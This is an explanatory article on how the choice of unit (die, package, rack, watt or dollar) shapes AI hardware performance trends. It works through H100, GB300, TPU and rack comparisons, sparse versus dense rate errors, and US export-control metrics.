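# Choosing the unit for AI hardware trend forecasts: die, package, rack, watt or dollar

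## The units and the arithmetic that connects them

AI chips are processors that carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel, which training and running AI models requires. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips provided about two thirds of the computing capacity in use.

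AI hardware forecasts project some measure of computing work per unit of silicon, equipment, power or money. When each product contained one piece of processor silicon, counting pieces or products gave the same number, but designers have since begun to join pieces together in one product. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has one piece and usually works in a server of eight chips. The GB300, released in 2025, comes in racks of 72 chips with two pieces each. Strictly, GB300 is the name of a board with one ordinary processor and two Blackwell Ultra AI chips, and a GB300 chip is one of those two. How much better the GB300 is than the H100 depends on which unit one divides by, so comparing them is a useful test case.

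### From die to data centre

Chipmakers project a circuit pattern through a mask onto a silicon wafer, one rectangle at a time, and later cut the wafer into dies. The largest rectangle the lithography machine can expose sets the largest practical die. The industry standard is 26 by 33 millimetres (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*), or 858 mm². Nvidia has worked close to that limit for years. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists die areas of 815 mm² for the Volta generation, 826 mm² for Ampere and 814 mm² for Hopper, the generation of the H100.

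The limit on die size may fall before it rises. The newest lithography machines print finer features, but ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* product page says their exposure field is half the size of that on older machines, which works out to 429 mm². ASML wants larger masks to restore the full field, and TechSpot reports a target date of 2033.

A designer who wants more silicon in one product therefore puts several dies side by side in a package, together with stacks of fast memory. Buyers call this package a chip. TechInsights' teardown of a Blackwell chip, *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), found two dies of nearly the maximum size and eight memory stacks. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* links the use of a second die to slow progress in single dies, since each Blackwell die has 104 billion transistors,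 only 30% more than Hopper's 80 billion.

Packages go into servers, servers into racks, and racks into data centres. These enclosures matter less than the scale-up domain, which is the group of chips whose links are fast enough for them to work closely together on one model. That domain is eight chips for the H100 and 72 in Nvidia's newer racks, hence the product name NVL72. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* points out that the name gives the size of the domain but doesn't indicate chip generation or link speed.

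Data slows down at every boundary on the way out. For the GB300 the figures are roughly these:

| Boundary | Link | Bandwidth each way |
|---|---|---|
| Die to die, inside a package | die-to-die interface | 5,000 GB/s |
| Chip to chip, inside the scale-up domain | NVLink | 900 GB/s per chip |
| Domain to domain, across the data centre | 800-gigabit network card | 100 GB/s per card |

Nvidia quotes 10 TB/s for the first link and 1.8 TB/s for the second because it adds the two directions together. (AnandTech presumes that the first figure is split evenly between them.) In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) count only one direction for Google's links, as network engineers do, and warn that some other makers' figures would be double. Comparing links without checking which convention each maker uses can therefore produce an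 error of a factor of two.

Messages also take time to cross a package, so a four-die package is some way from equivalent to one very large die. *NUNA* (Green, Won and colleagues, 2026) modelled a future chip with four full-size dies and found that a message could take up to 0.9 microseconds to cross the package, compared with 1 microsecond on the link to another chip. Earlier studies cited in the paper put communication between chips at more than 40% of total run time in some workloads.

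The amount of hardware in a package or a rack is not fixed. *ChipLight* (2026), an optimisation study, varies the number of dies per package in a simulated training cluster while holding the cluster's total peak rate constant. With optical links and careful tuning, clusters of small packages matched the throughput of clusters of large ones, although large packages made the cluster much cheaper. Google's racks each hold 64 of its TPU chips, and optical switches join 144 of these racks into a "pod" of 9,216 chips on one fast network, so counting by the rack would miss most of the machine.

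### Measures of work and rates of growth

The usual numerator is peak FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) the hardware could perform each second if every arithmetic unit were busy. Manufacturers calculate it from the hardware's design. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's figures assume a boost clock speed that a chip can sustain only for a limited time.

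A chip's peak rate depends on its number format. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the rate. Chipmakers also quote two rates for the same format. The dense rate counts every operation, while the sparse rate assumes that at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, which lets the hardware skip half the work. Nvidia lists four peak rates for the GB300 chip, all of them correct: 5 petaFLOP/s dense and 10 sparse with 8-bit numbers, and 15 dense and 20 sparse with 4-bit numbers (a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations a second).

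Mixing number formats, or dense and sparse rates, inflates a trend. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the claim that AI computing per chip rose a thousandfold from 2016 to 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace that figure to a comparison between 19 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and 20,000 teraFLOP/s at 4 bits with sparsity. Halving the bit width twice and switching to sparse rates account for a factor of eight, which leaves a factor of about 130 for everything else. One remedy is Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls, which multiplies the dense rate by the bit width. A chip that doubles its rate by halving its bit width therefore has the same TPP as before.

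A trend series takes one numerator and one denominator, collects the ratio for hardware from many years, and fits an exponential curve. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit

Y = α · e^(βt)

where t is the year. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope β. The annual growth factor is g = e^β and the doubling time is T = ln 2 / β, so that

g = 2^(1/T).

For example, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. With T = 0.75 years, g = 2^(1/0.75) ≈ 2.5, so quarterly sales of computing power grow about 2.5-fold each year. By contrast, Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that a single chip's performance grows 36% a year.

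The conversion is worth doing by hand because published figures are sometimes inconsistent. In its overview, Epoch AI reports that leading chips become "roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year" and double in efficiency about every 2.7 years. But growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and doubling every 2.7 years requires growth of only 29% a year. Over five years, the first rate gives a factor of 5.4 and the second 3.6. Jouppi and colleagues describe a 3,600-fold rise over eight years as annual growth of nearly 100%, but even 100% would give only a 256-fold rise, and the correct rate is about 178%. Their figure matches β, the slope of the logarithmic line, which is 1.02 here, so they may have read the slope as a percentage.

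The denominator needs the same care, because "per chip" has covered rather different objects. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat a package with several dies as one logical chip. They also note that Nvidia's K80, an older product in their data, had two dies on a board with a fairly slow link between them.

### The growth identity

The physical units form a chain of multiplications:

rack FLOP/s = FLOP/s per mm² × mm² per die × dies per package × packages per rack.

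Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the slope β of the rack series is the slope for FLOP/s per mm² plus the slopes of the other three factors. Base 2 is convenient because the sum is then measured in doublings.

Suppose a company sells a machine with one die per package and eight packages per rack. Each die measures 800 mm² and delivers 2 teraFLOP/s per mm². Two years later, the company sells a machine with the same dies, but with two per package and 32 packages per rack. Each die draws 800 watts and costs $16,000 in both years, and for simplicity nothing else draws power or costs money.

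| TeraFLOP/s per | Old machine | New machine | Doublings | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| die | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 | 0% |
| package | 1,600 | 3,200 | 1 | 41% |
| rack | 12,800 | 102,400 | 3 | 183% |
| watt | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| dollar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

The silicon in this example does not improve at all, yet the package series grows substantially and the rack series doubles every eight months. If the silicon had improved by half a doubling at the same power and price, every row would have risen by half a doubling more.

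The peak rate of a Google TPU pod rose about 3,600-fold from TPU v2 in 2017 to Ironwood in 2025. Jouppi and colleagues report that the peak rate per chip rose about 100-fold and the number of chips per pod rose 36-fold. On a logarithmic scale, adding chips accounts for 44% of the growth. Part of the per-chip gain also comes from aggregation, because an Ironwood package holds two compute dies, and part comes from the switch from 16-bit numbers in 2017 to 8-bit numbers in 2025. With 16-bit numbers in both years, the gain is about 50-fold per chip and about 1,800-fold per pod.

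When factors multiply, their percentage shares of growth only make sense as shares of its logarithm. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 40% of the growth in training compute came from larger numbers of chips, about 27% from better chips and about 33% from longer training runs. If compute had grown fourfold in a year, the product of those three factors would be four, with 1.74 times as many chips, each 1.45 times as fast, running 1.58 times as long.

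From H100 to GB300, dies per package went from one to two and chips per scale-up domain went from eight to 72, so aggregation alone gives a domain 2 × 9 = 18 times as many dies, each of about the same area. That is a little over four doublings in three years, before any change in performance per square millimetre. The factor of 9 assumes that "rack" means "scale-up domain". A buyer who had stacked four eight-chip H100 servers in one cabinet would count 32 chips before and 72 after, a factor of 2.25.

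### Why watts and dollars behave differently

In the invented example, the watt and dollar rows stayed flat, as did the die row. A second die adds power use and cost, so it increases the denominator as well as the numerator. With "per package" and "per rack", the denominator stays at one however much silicon goes inside. Watts and dollars can also be measured at any level, from a die to a whole data centre, so they allow comparison across levels.

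By Google's figures, a pod's rated power rose 123-fold over the same eight years and its peak rate per watt rose 29-fold. Those two factors also multiply to about 3,600. Dividing by power removes the growth that came from adding chips and from each newer chip drawing more power.

Real machines don't match the table exactly, because joining chips changes the watts and dollars needed per FLOP/s. Links, switches and cooling add watts and dollars without adding FLOP/s, while shared parts and cheaper manufacturing save some. In *ChipLight*'s simulations, cutting each die to a quarter of its size lowered the cluster's cost by about 23%. Measuring in watts or dollars captures these effects, unlike counting packages.

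Performance per watt and performance per dollar both depend on which equipment is counted. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, lists the chip in Nvidia's GB200, the GB300's predecessor, at a rated power of 1,200 watts and at 1,870 watts "all-in", which includes its share of the surrounding equipment. Peak FLOP/s per watt is about a third lower on the second figure. Dollar figures vary even more. Epoch AI's estimates of component cost cover the die, packaging, memory and board, but leave out network switches, ordinary processors, cooling and the building. Total cost of ownership includes most of those and spreads them over the life of the hardware. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (Qi He, 2025) explains that the price of a chip therefore depends on the network layout, the rack's power density and the assumed useful life. SemiAnalysis puts an hour of a GB200 chip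 at $1.86 for a very large owner and $4.00 at retail, so performance per dollar differs by a factor of about two for identical hardware.

### Usable compute, and what a forecast is for

A rack's peak rate is the sum of its chips' peak rates. Nvidia's figure of 1.1 exaFLOP/s for the GB300 rack is 72 chips at 15 petaFLOP/s each. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, objects to this kind of sum. Ten processors of 10 teraFLOP/s each do not deliver 100 teraFLOP/s together, because they wait for data and for each other, and few workloads divide evenly. The ratio of the achieved rate to the peak is the utilisation. Long training runs also lose time to failures. Google calls the fraction of effective progress that remains "goodput", and Jouppi and colleagues report 93% for the training of its Gemini 2.5 model. Assuming 40% utilisation, a cluster with 93% goodput would deliver 37% of its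 peak.

Usable compute is the work that a system delivers on a stated AI workload at a stated speed. Tirumala and Wong projected that, with 50 milliseconds allowed for each token (a word or part of one), the GB200 would deliver 6 times the H100's per-chip performance on a 175-billion-parameter model and 30 times on a 1.8-trillion-parameter model. No single ratio of peak performance could have produced both figures, though they are a vendor's projections from before the product shipped.

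Which ratio to forecast depends on the question. The size of the largest training run depends on how many chips can work on one job, so aggregation is real progress there. It lowers the cost of a fixed amount of work only if the joined silicon is also cheaper to buy or run. A utility or data-centre builder starts from a power supply. A supply of 100 megawatts would run about 83,000 GB200 chips by their own rating, but only about 53,000 by the all-in figure. The number of users a fleet can serve depends on memory and links as well as arithmetic, so that forecast needs a different numerator. Epoch AI estimates from its Inference Performance Index and chip sales data that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity.

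## Specification sheets for single chips: trends per die and per package

One of the longest-running trends in AI hardware comes from the specification sheets of single chips. Epoch AI plots the peak rates that manufacturers publish against release dates and fits an exponential curve, which shows performance per package rising by about 36% a year. Performance per package grew at that rate from the H100 to the GB300, but about three quarters of the growth came from adding a second die.

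### How Epoch AI builds its series

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 that researchers had used in notable machine learning experiments. For comparison, it included 1,948 other graphics processors from 2006 to 2021. All the peak rates for the accelerators were dense rates from manufacturers' specification sheets.

The study treated number formats separately. Its main trend, based on 45 chips, was for 32-bit arithmetic on a chip's ordinary processing units. Peak performance doubled every 2.3 years, or grew 35% a year, and the other graphics processors improved at nearly the same rate. Recent chips also have tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction. The dataset had 16-bit tensor rates for only eight chips, and the study gave no growth rate for them. Instead, it compared each chip's speed in the newer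 formats with its ordinary 32-bit speed. Tensor cores using 16-bit numbers were about 8 times as fast on average, and 15 times as fast on the H100. An eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of the 32-bit trend, but a chipmaker can switch from ordinary 32-bit units to 16-bit tensor cores only once.

Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, refitting the curve to 1,000 random samples of chips drawn from the dataset with repeats allowed. The middle 90% of the doubling times ran from 2.1 to 2.6 years, which corresponds to growth of 39% to 31% a year. This range reflects the uncertainty from which chips happen to be in the dataset, but it doesn't allow for a change in what a "chip" contains.

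Other columns in the same dataset help explain the growth. Transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, while clock speeds barely changed and die area rose only slightly before reaching the lithography limit. On a logarithmic scale, extra transistors account for about 80% of the growth in 32-bit performance, and more arithmetic per transistor accounts for the rest. Up to 2023, then, performance per package grew mostly because manufacturers fit more transistors into roughly the same area.

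The dataset has since become a public database, which launched with over 100 accelerators and now has over 180. A chip qualifies if someone has trained a notable model on it or if a major cloud provider rents it out for machine learning. Epoch AI also includes chips that were clearly designed for machine learning, judging by their description, number formats or product family. Ordinary processors don't qualify. Most of the numbers come from datasheets, and fields stay empty where a figure is missing or doesn't apply.

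Rahman estimated the 36% rate from this database for 16-bit arithmetic. Rahman attributes the growth to higher transistor counts, better manufacturing and more specialised designs, and treats tensor cores and newer number formats as additional gains. Epoch AI's launch announcement gave a much lower rate of about 20% a year for the raw number of operations, also excluding those additional gains, which implies a doubling time of 3.8 years. It gave no sample size or uncertainty interval for that rate. The 36% rate has better support because the 2023 study and Rahman found nearly the same rate for two different number formats, although their data overlap.

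### What counts as one chip

Each observation in Epoch AI's data is one product. The 2023 dataset lists a die size of 1,122 mm² for Nvidia's K80, well above the lithography limit, because it sums the areas of the product's two dies. One such product among 47 has little effect on a trend, but a whole generation of multi-die products, such as Blackwell, has a large effect.

Datasheets make it easy to record the wrong unit. For the GB200, Nvidia lists one set of figures for the 72-chip rack and another for a "superchip", a board with two AI chips. The board's 8-bit rate is 20 petaFLOP/s with sparsity, or 10 petaFLOP/s per chip. Without sparsity, each chip provides 5 petaFLOP/s, and each of its two dies provides 2.5 petaFLOP/s. The listed board figure is therefore eight times the dense rate per die, which is the rate to compare with a single-die chip's dense rate.

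*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) labels each product as a chip, a card or a system. An H100 is a card, for example, and a server of eight H100s is a system. The survey, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, plots peak performance against peak power for products ranging from sensors that draw less than a watt to servers that draw several kilowatts.

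The labels prevent the worst comparisons, but they don't show how many dies a product has. Nvidia's H100 and B200 are both labeled as cards, though the B200 has twice as many dies. d-Matrix's Corsair, which has two packages of four dies each, is also labeled as a card. Google's Ironwood is labeled as a chip, though it has two compute dies. The die count would need its own column.

The Lincoln survey also can't replace Epoch AI's series as a measure of growth. Reuther and colleagues remove products that have left the market or that a newer model from the same company has surpassed, so the plot shows what was on offer in 2025. They usually plot either the 8-bit integer rate or the 16-bit rate, depending on which suits the product. The largest systems they include are single servers, which leaves out racks such as the NVL72.

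### The step from the H100 to the GB300

The H100's specification table gives an 8-bit floating-point rate of 3,958 teraFLOP/s, and a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet explains that the rate without sparsity is half as high. The dense rate is therefore 1,979 teraFLOP/s. For the GB300, Nvidia lists 720 petaFLOP/s per rack, or 10 petaFLOP/s for each of 72 chips. That is the sparse rate, and the dense rate is 5 petaFLOP/s. The comparison is then

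5,000 / 1,979 ≈ 2.53 per package,

2,500 / 1,979 ≈ 1.26 per die.

Comparing the GB300's sparse rate, as listed in the rack table, with the H100's dense rate wrongly gives a factor of 5. The opposite mistake, comparing the GB300's dense rate with the H100's sparse rate, gives 1.26 per package, which happens to equal the correct figure per die.

The same chip can have different ratings in different products. Nvidia also sells Blackwell Ultra chips in an eight-chip server, the DGX B300, whose datasheet lists 72 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits. This is equivalent to 4.5 petaFLOP/s dense per chip, a tenth less than in the GB300 rack. At that rating, Blackwell Ultra's performance is 2.3 times the H100's per package and 1.14 times per die.

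The choice of number format matters more than the choice of version. All the rates here are dense:

| Number format | H100, teraFLOP/s | GB300 chip, teraFLOP/s | Ratio per package | Ratio per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 67 | about 80 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 990 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 1,979 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 4-bit on the GB300, 8-bit on the H100 | 1,979 | 15,000 | 7.6 | 3.8 |

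The top row uses 32-bit arithmetic, the format of Epoch AI's 2023 trend, and by that measure each die became slower. Nvidia no longer devotes a growing share of the chip to 32-bit arithmetic, so a trend based on it is now a poor measure of AI performance. The bottom row is the comparison behind Nvidia's claim of a 7.5-fold increase over the H100, and it includes a change of format as well as a second die. The 16-bit and 8-bit rows are the fairest basis for a trend because they agree with each other and each uses the same format on both chips.

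"8-bit" here has to mean floating-point numbers, because a series for 8-bit integers would show a sharp drop in this generation even though the chip is faster in the formats its designers expected customers to use. A GB300 rack is rated at 24 petaops (24 × 10^15 operations a second) for 8-bit integers, compared with 720 petaops for the GB200 rack. The GB300 figure works out to about a third of a petaop per chip, well below the H100.

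If the release years are taken as 2022 and 2025, the gain per package is a factor of 2.53 over three years, or 36% a year, which matches Rahman's rate almost exactly. Growth per die is only 8% a year, a doubling time of nearly nine years. On a logarithmic scale, the second die accounts for 75% of the gain per package.

These annual rates depend on the dates. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* notes that the GB300's 8-bit and 16-bit rates carry over from the GB200, which Nvidia announced in 2024. Counting two years instead of three raises growth to 59% a year per package and 12% per die. The 75% share stays the same, because it depends only on the two ratios.

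### Several generations per die and per square millimetre

A longer comparison shows that this reliance on extra dies is recent. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, had one die and a 16-bit tensor rate of 125 teraFLOP/s. The rates per square millimetre for the V100 and H100 are based on Tirumala and Wong's die areas. For the GB300, the table uses a range of die areas, from the H100's up to the lithography limit.

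| Chip | Dies | 16-bit teraFLOP/s per package | Per die | Per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 1 | 125 | 125 | 0.15 |
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 990 | 990 | 1.22 |
| GB300 (2025) | 2 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1.46–1.54 |

From the V100 to the H100, performance rose about eightfold in five years, or 51% a year. Both chips have one die of nearly the same area, so the growth rate is the same per package, per die and per square millimetre. The per-package and per-die rates differ only with the GB300, which has two dies. Over the eight years from the V100 to the GB300, performance rose 20-fold per package and 10-fold per die, and the second die accounts for 23% of the per-package growth on a log scale.

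Google's chips show a similar pattern over the same years. From TPU v2 to Ironwood, 16-bit performance rose 50-fold per package (63% a year) and about 25-fold per die (50% a year). Ironwood's second die accounts for 18% of the per-package growth, measured on a log scale.

Growth per die has been slow since 2022 because Hopper and Blackwell use two versions of the same manufacturing process, which Nvidia lists as TSMC's 4N and 4NP. Each Blackwell die has only 30% more transistors than Hopper's and performs 26% more 8-bit operations per second, so arithmetic per transistor did not improve. A move to a newer process could speed up growth per die again, so 8% a year is a poor long-term forecast.

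If dies kept improving at 8% a year, the number of dies per package would have to double every three years, to four in 2028 and eight in 2031, for packages to stay on the trend of 36% a year. Faster improvement per die would reduce the number needed. A forecast that extends the per-package trend should therefore include the assumed number of dies per package.

### Export rules and performance per square millimetre

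US export controls use the best-known measure of computing performance per area of silicon. The definitions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls. The full formula for Total Processing Performance (TPP) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

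MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C) per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the rate on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. The calculation sums over all the processing units on the integrated circuit. If different number formats give different totals, the highest total counts.

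TPP is the same across number formats only if halving the bits doubles the rate. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits. The GB300 has 40,000 at 16 or 8 bits, but its 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate, giving a TPP of 60,000 at 4 bits. By the official method, TPP therefore rises by a factor of 3.8 from the H100 to the GB300, compared with 2.5 for 8-bit arithmetic.

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. This area includes every logic die in the product made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced processes use, but excludes memory dies. Adding a second identical compute die doubles both TPP and area, so the density stays the same.

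Chips fall under the controls at these levels:

| Control category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The density thresholds date from 2023 and address the use of many small chips in place of one large one. SemiAnalysis explained that a company could build an AI supercomputer from chips that each stayed below a per-chip limit, provided that fast links joined them. Lowering the TPP limit alone would have been too broad. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a limit of 1,600 would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control. The V100, for example, has a TPP of 2,000, above the lower limit, but its performance density is only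 about 2.5, so it stays outside both categories. A die at the older TPP limit of 4,800 would have a density of 5.92 if its area were 811 mm² (4,800 / 5.92), which is close to full size.

Performance density is about 19 for the H100 and 35 to 37 for the GB300, an increase by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. Using 8-bit arithmetic for both chips reduces that factor to between 1.20 and 1.26, so most of the official improvement comes from the faster 4-bit format. The measure is useful for forecasting progress in silicon, but a series should use the same number format throughout. A designer can also lower the density by adding logic that does no arithmetic. A die with large on-chip memories will score lower than one packed with tensor cores, even if the memories make it faster in use.

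Regulators still need to count whole packages for some purposes, because a factory that makes dies may not know how many of them another company will put in one package. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a customer could order a die just below the transistor count that triggers extra checks and have a packaging company build it into a product above the performance limits. The 2025 rule therefore uses the total transistor count of the finished package. A chip from an unapproved designer can avoid the presumption that it needs a licence if the factory or an approved packaging company attests that the total is below 30 billion. The company estimates the count by multiplying each die's area by the transistor density of its manufacturing process.

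The choice of unit can decide which side of a limit a product falls on. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. A GB200 chip exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 40,000 and 8,000 GB/s. A hypothetical chip with one of its dies and half its memory bandwidth would be under both, at 20,000 and 4,000 GB/s. (The policy covers only products already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so a newly designed half-chip would not qualify.)

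### Memory, links and utilisation

The bandwidth limit in the 2026 rule covers something that a peak arithmetic rate leaves out. Memory and links don't always improve at the same pace as arithmetic. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, memory capacity and bandwidth took about four years to double, far longer than arithmetic. Nvidia's comparison allows the same calculation for the standard step:

| Specification | H100 | GB300 chip | Ratio per package | Ratio per die |
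|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit rate, petaFLOP/s | 1.98 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Memory capacity, GB | 80 | 288 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| NVLink bandwidth, both directions, GB/s | 900 | 1,800 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Memory bandwidth grew nearly as much as 8-bit arithmetic this time, which is much better than the earlier trend. As with arithmetic, most of the gain came from the larger package. Link bandwidth per die didn't improve. Rated power also doubled, from 700 to 1,400 watts, so the gain in arithmetic per watt is about the same as the gain per die.

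A series based on peak 8-bit arithmetic rates would show no progress from the GB200 to the GB300, even though memory capacity rose by half, from 192 to 288 GB, and the chip can calculate exponentials about twice as fast. Models need many exponentials for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in a text. Whether these changes help a user depends on the model and the length of the text.

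Specification sheets also omit utilisation. Epoch AI's 2023 study put the usual range for training at 20% to 70% of peak, and its later guidance for large distributed training runs is 30% to 50%. Raising utilisation on an H100 from 40% to 50%, within both ranges, would add almost as much work as the entire gain per die from the H100 to the GB300.

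## Specification sheets for whole racks, and what remains after dividing by power

Specification sheets for complete machines show much faster growth than those for single chips. A server with eight H100s has a dense 8-bit rate of about 16 petaFLOP/s, and a GB300 rack has 360, nearly 23 times as much. Most of the increase comes from putting more chips in the machine, which also raises its power use. Per watt of rated power, the GB300 rack's peak rate is only about 1.7 times the H100 server's.

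### A series of complete machines

The table below uses dense 16-bit rates because the older chips have no 8-bit floating-point mode. The chips in each machine form a single scale-up domain.

| System | Chips | 16-bit petaFLOP/s | Rated power, kW | TeraFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-2 (2018) | 16 | 2.0 | 10 | 0.20 |
| DGX A100 (2020) | 8 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 0.38 |
| DGX H100 (2022) | 8 | 7.9 | 10.2 | 0.78 |
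| GB200 NVL72 (2024) | 72 | 180 | 120 | 1.50 |
| GB300 NVL72 (2025) | 72 | 180 | 135 | 1.33 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026) | 72 | 288 | 180–250 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Google Ironwood pod (2025) | 9,216 | 21,300 | 8,900 (chips only) | 2.4 |

The first three machines are Nvidia servers and the next three are Nvidia racks. Nvidia's data sheet for the DGX H100 lists a maximum of about 10.2 kW. The power figures for the two older servers and the Ironwood chip follow from the peak rates and efficiencies in an appendix to *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025). Nvidia lists about 120 kW for the GB200 rack, and Lenovo lists 135 kW for its version of the GB300 rack. The range for Vera Rubin is an estimate, explained below, because Nvidia's specification table has no power figure for it.

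Each step in the Nvidia series splits into a change in the number of chips and a change in the rate per chip:

| Step | Chips | Rate per chip | Rate per machine | Rated power | Rate per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-2 to DGX A100 | × 0.5 | × 2.5 | × 1.2 | × 0.65 | × 1.9 |
| DGX A100 to DGX H100 | × 1 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 | × 1.6 | × 2.0 |
| DGX H100 to GB200 NVL72 | × 9 | × 2.5 | × 23 | × 12 | × 1.9 |
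| GB200 NVL72 to GB300 NVL72 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.1 | × 0.9 |
| GB300 NVL72 to Vera Rubin NVL72 | × 1 | × 1.6 | × 1.6 | × 1.3–1.9 | × 0.9–1.2 |

In the first three steps, Nvidia halved the number of chips per machine, then kept it the same, then multiplied it by nine. As a result, the peak rate per machine grew by factors ranging from 1.2 to 23, but the peak rate per watt roughly doubled each time. Over those six years, the peak rate rose 90-fold per machine and 7.5-fold per watt, so 45% of the growth on a logarithmic scale remains after dividing by power. For the jump from the DGX H100 to the GB200 rack, only 21% remains, because the extra chips account for 70% of that jump.

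The last two steps look worse, partly because of the number format. The GB300 has the same 16-bit and 8-bit rates as the GB200 but draws more power, so its efficiency falls by 11% in both formats. With 4-bit numbers, its efficiency rises by a third, from 6 to 8 dense teraFLOP/s per watt.

Vera Rubin widens the gap between 8-bit and 16-bit performance. Nvidia's earlier chips performed twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16. For each Rubin chip, Nvidia lists dense rates of 4 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits and 17.5 at 8 bits, a ratio of more than four. The rack's 8-bit rate is therefore 3.5 times the GB300's, but its 16-bit rate is only 1.6 times as high. SemiAnalysis also finds an increase of roughly 3.5 times over the GB200 for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Per watt, the Rubin rack's 8-bit rate would be 1.9 to 2.6 times the GB300 rack's.

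### A sparse rate that hides a doubling

Liang's appendix lists 3.137 teraFLOP/s per watt for the DGX H100 server, using a sparse rate, and 3.000 for the GB200 rack, using a dense one. Both figures are for 8-bit numbers, but the apparent 4% fall in efficiency is not a like-for-like comparison because it mixes sparse and dense rates.

The DGX H100 data sheet lists 32 petaFLOP/s, and dividing by 10,200 watts gives 3.137 teraFLOP/s per watt. The listed figure matches the sparse rate of eight H100 chips, which Nvidia's H100 data sheet gives as 3,958 teraFLOP/s each, or 31.7 petaFLOP/s in total. Their dense rate is half that. The GB200 rack has 72 chips with a dense rate of 5 petaFLOP/s each, or 360 petaFLOP/s in total, and dividing by 120 kW gives exactly 3.000 teraFLOP/s per watt.

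Using dense rates for both machines gives

DGX H100: 15,832 / 10,200 ≈ 1.55 teraFLOP/s per watt,

GB200 NVL72: 360,000 / 120,000 = 3.00 teraFLOP/s per watt.

Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of 1.93, or 39% a year over two years. The mistake hid an entire doubling.

A comparison with single chips would have revealed the error. The same appendix lists 2.857 teraFLOP/s per watt for a single H100. A server has the same chips plus ordinary processors, memory and fans, which use power without adding to the listed rate, so its performance per watt can't be higher than the chip's.

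The DGX A100 entry has the same problem. It lists 5,000 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, but eight A100s at the listed 312 each total only 2,496. The DGX-2 entry is correct because its chips had no sparse mode. In the uncorrected table, efficiency nearly quadruples from the DGX-2 to the DGX A100, then falls slightly at the GB200 rack. With corrected figures, it roughly doubles both times.

The same mistake is easy to make with newer racks. Nvidia lists a dense 8-bit rate of 1,260 petaFLOP/s for the Rubin rack but a sparse 8-bit rate of 720 for the GB300 rack. Dividing 1,260 by 720 gives a gain of 1.75 times, half the true gain. Halving the sparse rate doesn't always give the dense one, either. The GB300 rack's 4-bit rates are 1,440 petaFLOP/s sparse and 1,080 dense, so halving the sparse rate would understate the dense rate by a third.

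### How many chips make a rack

Nvidia sells the same generation of chip in racks of very different sizes. Its *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for large installations, puts four DGX B300 servers in a rack, for a total of 32 Blackwell Ultra chips. That rack draws about 56 kW and has a combined peak rate of 144 petaFLOP/s for dense 8-bit operations. The GB300 NVL72 rack has 72 of the same chips and 2.5 times the peak rate. The peak rate per watt differs by only 4%, at 2.57 teraFLOP/s for the SuperPOD rack and 2.67 for the NVL72.

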